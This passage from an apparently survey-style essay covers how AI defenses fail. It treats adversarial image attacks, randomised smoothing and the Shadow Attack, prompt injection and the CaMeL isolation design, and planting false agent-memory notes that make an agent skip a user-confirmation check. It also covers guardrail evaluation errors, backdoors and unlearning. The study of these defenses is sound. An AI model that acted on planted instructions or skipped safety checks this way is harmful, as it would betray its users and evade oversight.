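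Few of these gains have reached widely used systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used plain PGD on publicly available image models to alter images, then sent them to commercial chatbots that accept pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across six models, 22% to 100% of their attempts made a chatbot mistake one person for another or accept explicit images it should have rejected. They had no access to the commercial models' weights.

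### Randomised smoothing

The evidence for adversarial training still consists of attacks that failed to do better. A certified defense instead comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated budget alters the output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave such a proof for a method that works with any classifier, including networks large enough for ImageNet. Other researchers had proposed the method earlier with weaker guarantees.

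The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

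$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 1.28.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5, and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then the radius is $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. On a scale where 1 is full brightness, an attacker within this radius could change one colour value by 163 of the 255 steps, or a hundred values by 16 steps each, and the answer would still be "cat".

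The proof works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Altering the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only a little, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote cannot change much. The worst case for the defender is a network with a flat boundary between "cat" and "dog" at right angles to the attacker's change. Even then, a change of size 0.4 leaves the share of "cat" votes at $\Phi(1.28 - 0.4/0.5)$, or about 68%, and the share falls to 50% only when the change reaches 0.64. The bound holds for any network, so the attacker gains nothing by studying this one. Random resizing and SmoothLLM also used random changes to disrupt attacks, but random resizing had no proof, and SmoothLLM's guarantee depended on an assumption about how attacks behave.

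Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Because the sample was finite, they could not certify a radius larger than about four times the noise level, even if every copy got the same label.

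Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker can push the vote towards a tie, so that the classifier often gives no answer, using a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. This is possible because the basic guarantee only rules out a different label.

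The next table shows the trade-off on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise makes larger certificates possible but also hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls from 67% to 44%.

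These radii are small compared with the budgets in the usual image tests. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, the same budget allows a change of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. The certificates therefore do not cover the standard ℓ∞ attack, although the classifier may resist some of it.

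Other methods certify the ℓ∞ budget directly. CROWN-IBP, for example, calculates layer by layer how far each value inside the network could move, and issues a certificate if the label cannot change. RobustBench lists one CROWN-IBP network with 32.24% proven accuracy and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But that network labels only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

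### Attacks that leave the proof intact

A certificate guarantees that the label is the same throughout a region around the image, but not that the label is right. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this to make images that a certified classifier mislabels but still certifies.

The Shadow Attack changes an image by much more than the certified radius, but in a way that is hard to notice. It penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in average colour and differences between the red, green and blue values, so the change resembles a soft shadow across the picture. The attack also averages its loss over many noisy copies of the image, so that nearly all of them get the same wrong label and the certified radius is large. In one example, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a certificate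 with a large radius.

The attack found such a picture for every CIFAR-10 image on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. At a noise level of 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the attack images and 0.47 for ordinary ones, so a user who took a large radius as a sign of a reliable label would have trusted the attack images more. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where the average radius at the same noise level was 0.38 for attack images and 0.61 for ordinary ones. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet to save computing time, which may explain some of the difference.

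Ghiasi and colleagues state that their attack does not invalidate any certificate. Each certificate remains true because no small change to the attacked image alters its wrong label. The attack also does not contradict Cohen and colleagues' claim, since it uses changes outside the certified radius. It does refute the idea that a certified image has not been tampered with.

Rounding errors are a more direct threat, because they can produce a different label inside the certified radius. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits these errors to find adversarial examples within the certified radius for linear classifiers, whose radius has a simple exact formula, and for a neural network that a prominent verification program had checked. The attack worked less often when the researchers measured the size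 of each change exactly, but it still sometimes succeeded, which the theory rules out. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) demonstrates a similar problem for randomised smoothing. The theorems remain correct in both cases, and both papers propose safe ways to do the calculations.

### Isolation by design

No comparable proof exists for a language model's response to hostile text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a technical director at the centre identified only as David C explained why one may never exist.

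In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command in SQL, a language for controlling databases, into a form field such as the box for a name, and a badly written program passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. In his view, training a model to prefer real instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks.

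Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, argues that a defense that works 99% of the time is not good enough for security. If protection against SQL injection were only that reliable, he writes, no online activity that relies on SQL databases would be safe.

David C recommends ordinary software rules that limit what the system can do, whatever the model decides. He cites *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues that introduced CaMeL, as one of the first major publications on this approach.

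CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads emails, web pages and files, but it has no tools and can only return the values the program requests, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Anna the minutes of Tuesday's meeting. The first model writes a program that finds the minutes, looks up Anna's address and sends the email. An attacker has added a line to the minutes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. This line may completely fool the model that reads the minutes, but the program has no forwarding step and that model cannot add one. If the attacker instead plants a false address for Anna in the minutes, the software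 records that the address came from the minutes rather than the user's contacts, and a rule can then block the email or ask the user to confirm it.

The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 all depended on a model to handle hostile text correctly. CaMeL assumes that the model reading the text will fail and limits the damage that failure can do. Nasr and colleagues did not include CaMeL in their tests, so the case for its security rests on the argument about its design. Its security also depends on its rules, since a rule that lets the assistant send email to any address would not stop it from using the false address.

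The protection covers the assistant's actions but not the accuracy of its reports. If a user asks for a summary of a web page written by an attacker, the attacker can still make the summary false, because the summary is one of the values the program requested.

The design also makes some tasks hard or impossible. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever Anna's latest email requests, the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the email, and letting the email choose the steps would remove the protection. Someone also has to write the rules, and stricter rules mean the user is asked for approval more often.

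David C passes on a simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that reads email from strangers should have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. This limits the damage without a planning system like CaMeL, but it rules out many of the uses that make such assistants attractive. He advises organisations to log what their systems do, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may be visible. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

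## Why the pattern repeats: the attacker's second move and one-sided evidence

Image classifiers, chatbots and software agents are very different programs, but their defenses have failed in much the same way for ten years. This is mostly because defenders publish first and attackers respond, and because a failed attack shows only that this particular attack failed.

### The order of play

Let $V(d,a)$ be the accuracy that a model with defense $d$ keeps under attack $a$. The defender wants this number to be high and the attacker wants it to be low. If the defender commits first, the attacker picks whichever attack does the most damage to that defense. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the best reply to that attack. The defender never does better by committing first:

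$$\max_d \min_a V(d,a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_d V(d,a)$$

For any defense $d$ and attack $a$, the worst-case accuracy of $d$ is at most $V(d,a)$, and the best accuracy any defense reaches against $a$ is at least $V(d,a)$. Therefore, even the highest worst-case accuracy of any defense is no higher than the best accuracy a defense can reach against any given attack.

The gap can be large. Suppose there are two defenses and two attacks, and each defense stops only one of the attacks:

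| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 90% | 10% |
| Defense B | 10% | 90% |

If the defender commits to defense A, the attacker uses attack 2, and if the defender commits to B, the attacker uses attack 1. Accuracy is 10% in both cases. A defender who sees the attack before choosing always keeps 90%, so the 80-point difference comes entirely from who chooses first.

This game also never settles, because it has no pure equilibrium. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines one as a classifier and an attack such that no other attack would fool the classifier better and no other classifier would do better against the attack. In the table, the attacker gains by switching at 90% and the defender gains by switching at 10%.

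Researchers who test a defense on a static benchmark can see the attacks while they design the defense, so they move second and can report the 90% accuracy. They have this advantage even if they never train on the benchmark, because they can try several designs and publish the one with the best score. After publication the attacker moves second, and accuracy drops to 10%. Nasr and colleagues observed that defenses reporting near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

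A defense may still hold up when the attacker moves second. Suppose a defense C keeps 60% accuracy against both attacks. A defender who commits first should choose C, because its worst-case accuracy is 60% and that of the others is 10%. But a researcher who compares defenses on a benchmark with only attack 1 would discard C, because it scores 30 points below A. Adversarial training is the closest real example of C, because the attacker moves second during training too.

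### Hidden randomness

The defender can also hide part of the choice by flipping a coin for each input to choose between A and B. If the attacker knows the odds but not the result, either attack leaves an average accuracy of 50% rather than 10%.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example with two specific classifiers. Half of the inputs are at 0 on a line and belong to the negative class. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter at +1, and these belong to the positive class. One classifier labels only the point at +1 positive and the other labels only the point at −1 positive, so each is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. An attacker who can move every input by a distance of 1 can make either classifier wrong on all of them.

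If the defender picks one of the two classifiers at random, the error rate under attack falls to 75%, because the attacker has to push the inputs at 0 either left or right and each push fools only one classifier. If the attacker always pushes right, the defender can lower the error rate to 50% by switching to the classifier that ignores the right-hand point. If the attacker pushes at random too, the error rate stays at 75% and neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

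Randomizing helps only if no single attack works against both options. If the two-by-two game had a third attack that left 10% accuracy against both A and B, the coin flip would be useless. Athalye and colleagues searched for such an attack when they averaged gradients over many random draws to break random resizing.

Randomisation also helps less when the attacker can try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a randomised model labels an altered image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.5$, the model has a 12.5% chance of being right on all three of three submissions. Even at $p = 0.99$, it has only a 37% chance of being right on all of a hundred.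 The attacker submits the same image each time and needs to see only the label.

Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a version that adds the same noise patterns every time, so repeating a query always gives the same answer. The random version was less robust against a persistent attacker, even with the usual 100 noisy copies per prediction. This difference matters only where attempts take little effort and failures carry no penalty. Chatbots often meet both conditions, because most of them choose their words partly at random and a user can send the same prompt again.

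The team also measured how much robustness came from unpredictability by running PGD against random and fixed versions of three defenses. For randomised smoothing, the two versions scored the same once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. A defense that cleans images with an energy-based model also did equally well either way. Only DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with an image generator, did worse when fixed. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns matched the result with fresh noise. An attacker could easily learn three patterns, so unpredictability probably explains little of DiffPure's measured robustness.

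### What a failed attack shows

The second fact concerns evidence. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that no allowed attack can make the model get wrong. Researchers can only run some finite set of attacks $A$. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model labels input $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. Counting each input's worst attack, as Carlini and colleagues ask, gives

$$R_A = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a \in A} f(a(x))$$

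Adding an attack to $A$ can only lower a score from 1 to 0 or leave it unchanged. The measured value $R_A$ is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the rate an attacker can achieve.

Suppose researchers run three attacks on a model that labels all of 100 test inputs correctly without an attack:

| Attack | Inputs it fools | Accuracy |
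|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 40 | 60% |
| Second | 31 to 70 | 60% |
| Third | 61 to 90 | 70% |
| Worst attack for each input | 1 to 90 | 10% |

The best single attack leaves 60% accuracy, but the three together fool 90 of the 100 inputs, so the per-input figure is 10%. A fourth attack might fool only inputs 91 to 96. Alone it would leave 94% accuracy, yet adding it would cut the per-input figure to 4%. With only the first three attacks, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. A proof could narrow that range by giving a lower bound, but only for the inputs on which someone computed it.

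Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker has to show only one way past a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best fail to prove that a defense is broken.

One-sided evidence also makes mistakes easier to miss. In most machine-learning experiments, a bug makes a new method look worse, so its inventors have a reason to look for it, but a bug in an attack makes the defense look better. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how researchers applied them, and that people who have spent a long time building a defense easily come to believe in it. The single misplaced line in SABRE's evaluation code was such an error.

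### Zero successes in 300 attempts

Confidence intervals can hide the problem. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) defends agents that keep notes about their own work. An attacker who can write to the notes adds a false entry saying that a safety check, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase, has already happened, and the agent skips the check. The defense, PoEM, keeps a separate log that only the agent's trusted code can write to, and the agent may skip a check only if the log contains a record that it ran.

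On each of three language models, reworded false notes succeeded in 0 of 300 attempts against PoEM. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 1.3%. With no successes, the upper limit depends only on the number of attempts $n$:

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{303.84} \approx 1.3\%$$

The 300 attempts consisted of five wordings, each tried 20 times in each of three tasks. The interval estimates how often these five wordings would succeed over many more attempts. It does not cover any other wording, and an attacker will search for one that works rather than draw one at random.

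The same experiment shows how misleading such an interval can be. Rahman and Kim also tested SENTINEL, an earlier defense that scans the notes for suspicious phrases. On GPT-4o, the original false notes succeeded in 0 of 180 attempts, giving an interval with an upper limit of 2.1%, but the reworded notes succeeded in all 300 attempts.

The argument from PoEM's design is better evidence for it, because an attacker who cannot write to the log cannot add an entry by rewording a note. Rahman and Kim also attacked the design directly. They tried to forge a log entry without the secret key, relied on a genuine entry about a different subject, and described a source as exempt from checking. All three attacks failed. They acknowledge that PoEM protects only the decisions connected to it, and that an old entry still allows checks to be skipped after the data have changed. The 1.3% figure does not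 cover attacks that use either gap.

### Harder to define and to score

Both facts matter more for language models. Rando and colleagues argue that the move from image classifiers to chatbots made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The missing limit on the attacker matters because the defender commits first, and each attack added to the attacker's options can only lower the accuracy the defender can guarantee. Chatbot attackers have many more options than image attackers, and some may even retrain the model or delete parts of it. This makes sense for chatbots because an attacker who wants one dangerous answer doesn't care whether the model still works well otherwise. Allowing it in the image setting would be absurd, since the attacker could simply train the classifier to be wrong.

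Researchers also disagree about what counts as an attack. If a jailbreak is any input that leads a model to produce harmful text, then asking it to repeat a harmful passage the user just typed counts, even though the user learns nothing new.

Measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness only if successful attacks are scored correctly. Anyone can check whether a classifier has mislabelled a picture of a cat, so a successful image attack is lasting proof. Non-experts find it hard to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for a bomb would work. If a judge model wrongly counts useless replies as harmful, the measured robustness can be lower than the true robustness, and it is no longer an upper bound. Published breaks can then be as unreliable as published defenses.

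Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams testing a product with the same name may be testing different systems. A later team that fails to reproduce an attack often can't tell whether the attack was weak or the company had changed the model.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems only look harder because researchers have stopped studying toy versions of them. Researchers could define a toy problem for chatbots, for example by allowing only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but most have preferred to study realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is useful even when the harm is hard to measure. For scientific progress, though, they recommend narrow, formal problems, because they think a field that cannot solve those is unlikely to solve broader ones.

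### Privacy, backdoors and unlearning

The same failures occur when the attacker isn't trying to cause a wrong answer. In a model inversion attack, someone with a model's weights uses an image generator to reconstruct the faces of people in its training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, re-tested nine defenses against this attack, along with ordinary models. They changed the standard attack's loss and made its steps ten times larger. On FaceScrub, a dataset of faces, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

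The largest increase was for NegLS, a defense that suppresses the gradients the attack follows. The share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Without a defense, the share rose from 82.3% to 96.9%, so NegLS still protected some people, but far fewer than it appeared to in the standard test.

The measured success of an attack also depends on the classifier used to score it. Smith and colleagues used two classifiers to score the same faces, reconstructed from one adversarially trained model. A standard classifier recognised 43.0% of them, and an adversarially trained one recognised 90.1%. Neither perfectly measures what a person would recognise, but a low score from one classifier is weak evidence of privacy.

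Nasr and colleagues list published breaks of several unlearning methods and of defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through the training data. Both unlearning methods and backdoor defenses are hard to test on large language models. According to Rando and colleagues, a rigorous backdoor experiment needs a clean model trained from scratch for comparison, which can cost millions of dollars. Unlearning has an exact solution when the aim is to remove the influence of a single record, but developers now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. A model that no longer states a fact may still store it, so a test in which the model fails to answer shows only that one attempt to extract the fact failed.

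### An error that a stronger attack would not reveal

Most failures described so far came from weak attacks, but a better attack cannot fix every evaluation. Many companies put a filter model, or guardrail, in front of a chatbot that also refuses harmful requests itself. Published attack success rates combine the effects of both. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted guardrail blocks and chatbot refusals separately. Anyone who runs the system can do this easily, because the guardrail replaces the chatbot's answer with a fixed message whenever it blocks a request.

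One experiment used harmful requests to test two open models that accept text and images, with a guardrail called WildGuard that reads only text. In two of the three settings, the attacker disguised each request, for example as a programming exercise. The table gives the results per 100 requests.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
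|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row can happen only in a test, where the researchers have the plain request on file and their program may pass it to the guardrail. A deployed guardrail receives the disguised request instead. Attack success was 1% when the guardrail read the plain request and 25% to 48% when it read what the attacker had sent. A better disguise would not expose this error, because the test program would still give the guardrail the plain request.

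The error in effect lets the defender move second again, this time on every input. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier guidelines covered what a test may withhold from the attacker, whereas they address what a test may give to the defense. For another defense, ECSO, the largest measured benefit on commercial models fell from 63 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 3 once the defense read only what the attacker had sent.

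Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the reference code for ECSO, which has a single field for the prompt and so cannot distinguish the attacker's text from the original request. Four other test programs and a widely used benchmark had related weaknesses in how they store the two texts. But they found no other published figure that the problem had inflated, and they claim only that the risk exists.

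The share of requests the guardrail blocks also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused some of them anyway. Compared with the same models without a guardrail, WildGuard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it received the disguised requests. When it received the plain requests instead, the reduction was 38 to 59 points, which overstates the benefit by a factor of three to six.

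### Objections and replies

The published breaks cannot give a failure rate for all defenses. Failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones, so the literature probably contains too many breaks. Researchers may also choose weak targets. Athalye and colleagues avoided this in 2018 by taking nearly every relevant paper from one conference, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially chosen. Selection is a bigger concern for language models, because Nasr and colleagues picked twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques and nobody has examined a complete set. Reported scores don't show which defenses are strong either, because many of the defenses that broke had excellent scores.

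Nasr and colleagues defend testing against unlimited attackers, even though real attackers have limited time and money and some know little about the system. They wanted to find out whether a defense works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break. Like Athalye and colleagues, they make an exception for a defense that is as hard to break as a good cipher, but not for one that a group of rented processors can break in 24 hours.

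A defender may still test against a weaker attacker, provided that the defender states this assumption and it is reasonable. Carlini and colleagues reject one popular choice, an attacker who is unaware of the defense, as in the 2017 tests of detectors. Carlini and Wagner later regretted not saying explicitly that they had included this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it, and they asked researchers to stop citing their paper to justify such tests.

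Companies can patch a system after a break, which gives the defender another move. In the two-by-two game, suppose the defender needs one day to switch defenses and the attacker needs nine days to find the attack that beats the new one. Accuracy is then 10% on one day in ten and 90% on the others, an average of 82%. If the defender needs nine days and the attacker one, the average is 18%. Patching works well when the company notices attacks quickly and each success does little damage, as with spam. It works badly when a single success does lasting harm, because a company can't take back stolen files or a dangerous recipe. Developers who release a model's weights can't patch the copies that people have already downloaded. Cheaper automated attacks also reduce the time attackers need to beat a new defense.

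Partial protection often has value. Spotlighting, for example, cut the success rate of the search attack on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. How much this helps depends on how many chances the attacker gets. If an attacker targets five separate tasks, each with an independent 47% chance of success, at least one attack succeeds 96% of the time, compared with 99.9% without the defense.

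Rando and colleagues similarly distinguish the average case from the worst case. They grant that newer models are generally harder to attack, but argue that the worst case has barely improved because attackers can still get harmful answers from most models.

The value of partial protection also depends on how common attacks are. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are rare and mistakes on hostile inputs do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy and kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, while an ordinary network keeps almost none. If one input in a thousand were hostile, then over a million inputs the defense would cause about 79,000 extra mistakes on ordinary images and prevent about 460 on hostile ones. It would be worthwhile only if a mistake on a hostile image did at least about 170 times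 as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one.

Publication incentives probably explain why errors that make a defense look stronger survive until publication. Researchers need good results to publish a defense, and they are usually the ones who test it. Checking other people's work is also slow. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as it did attacking them, and few reviewers could spend that much time.

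Even a careful and disinterested researcher would have to search an enormous set of possible attacks and could still miss the one that works, so incentives do not explain why such errors are so easy to make. They also do not explain which defenses broke, since Mądry and colleagues tested their own defense under the same incentives and their claim held.
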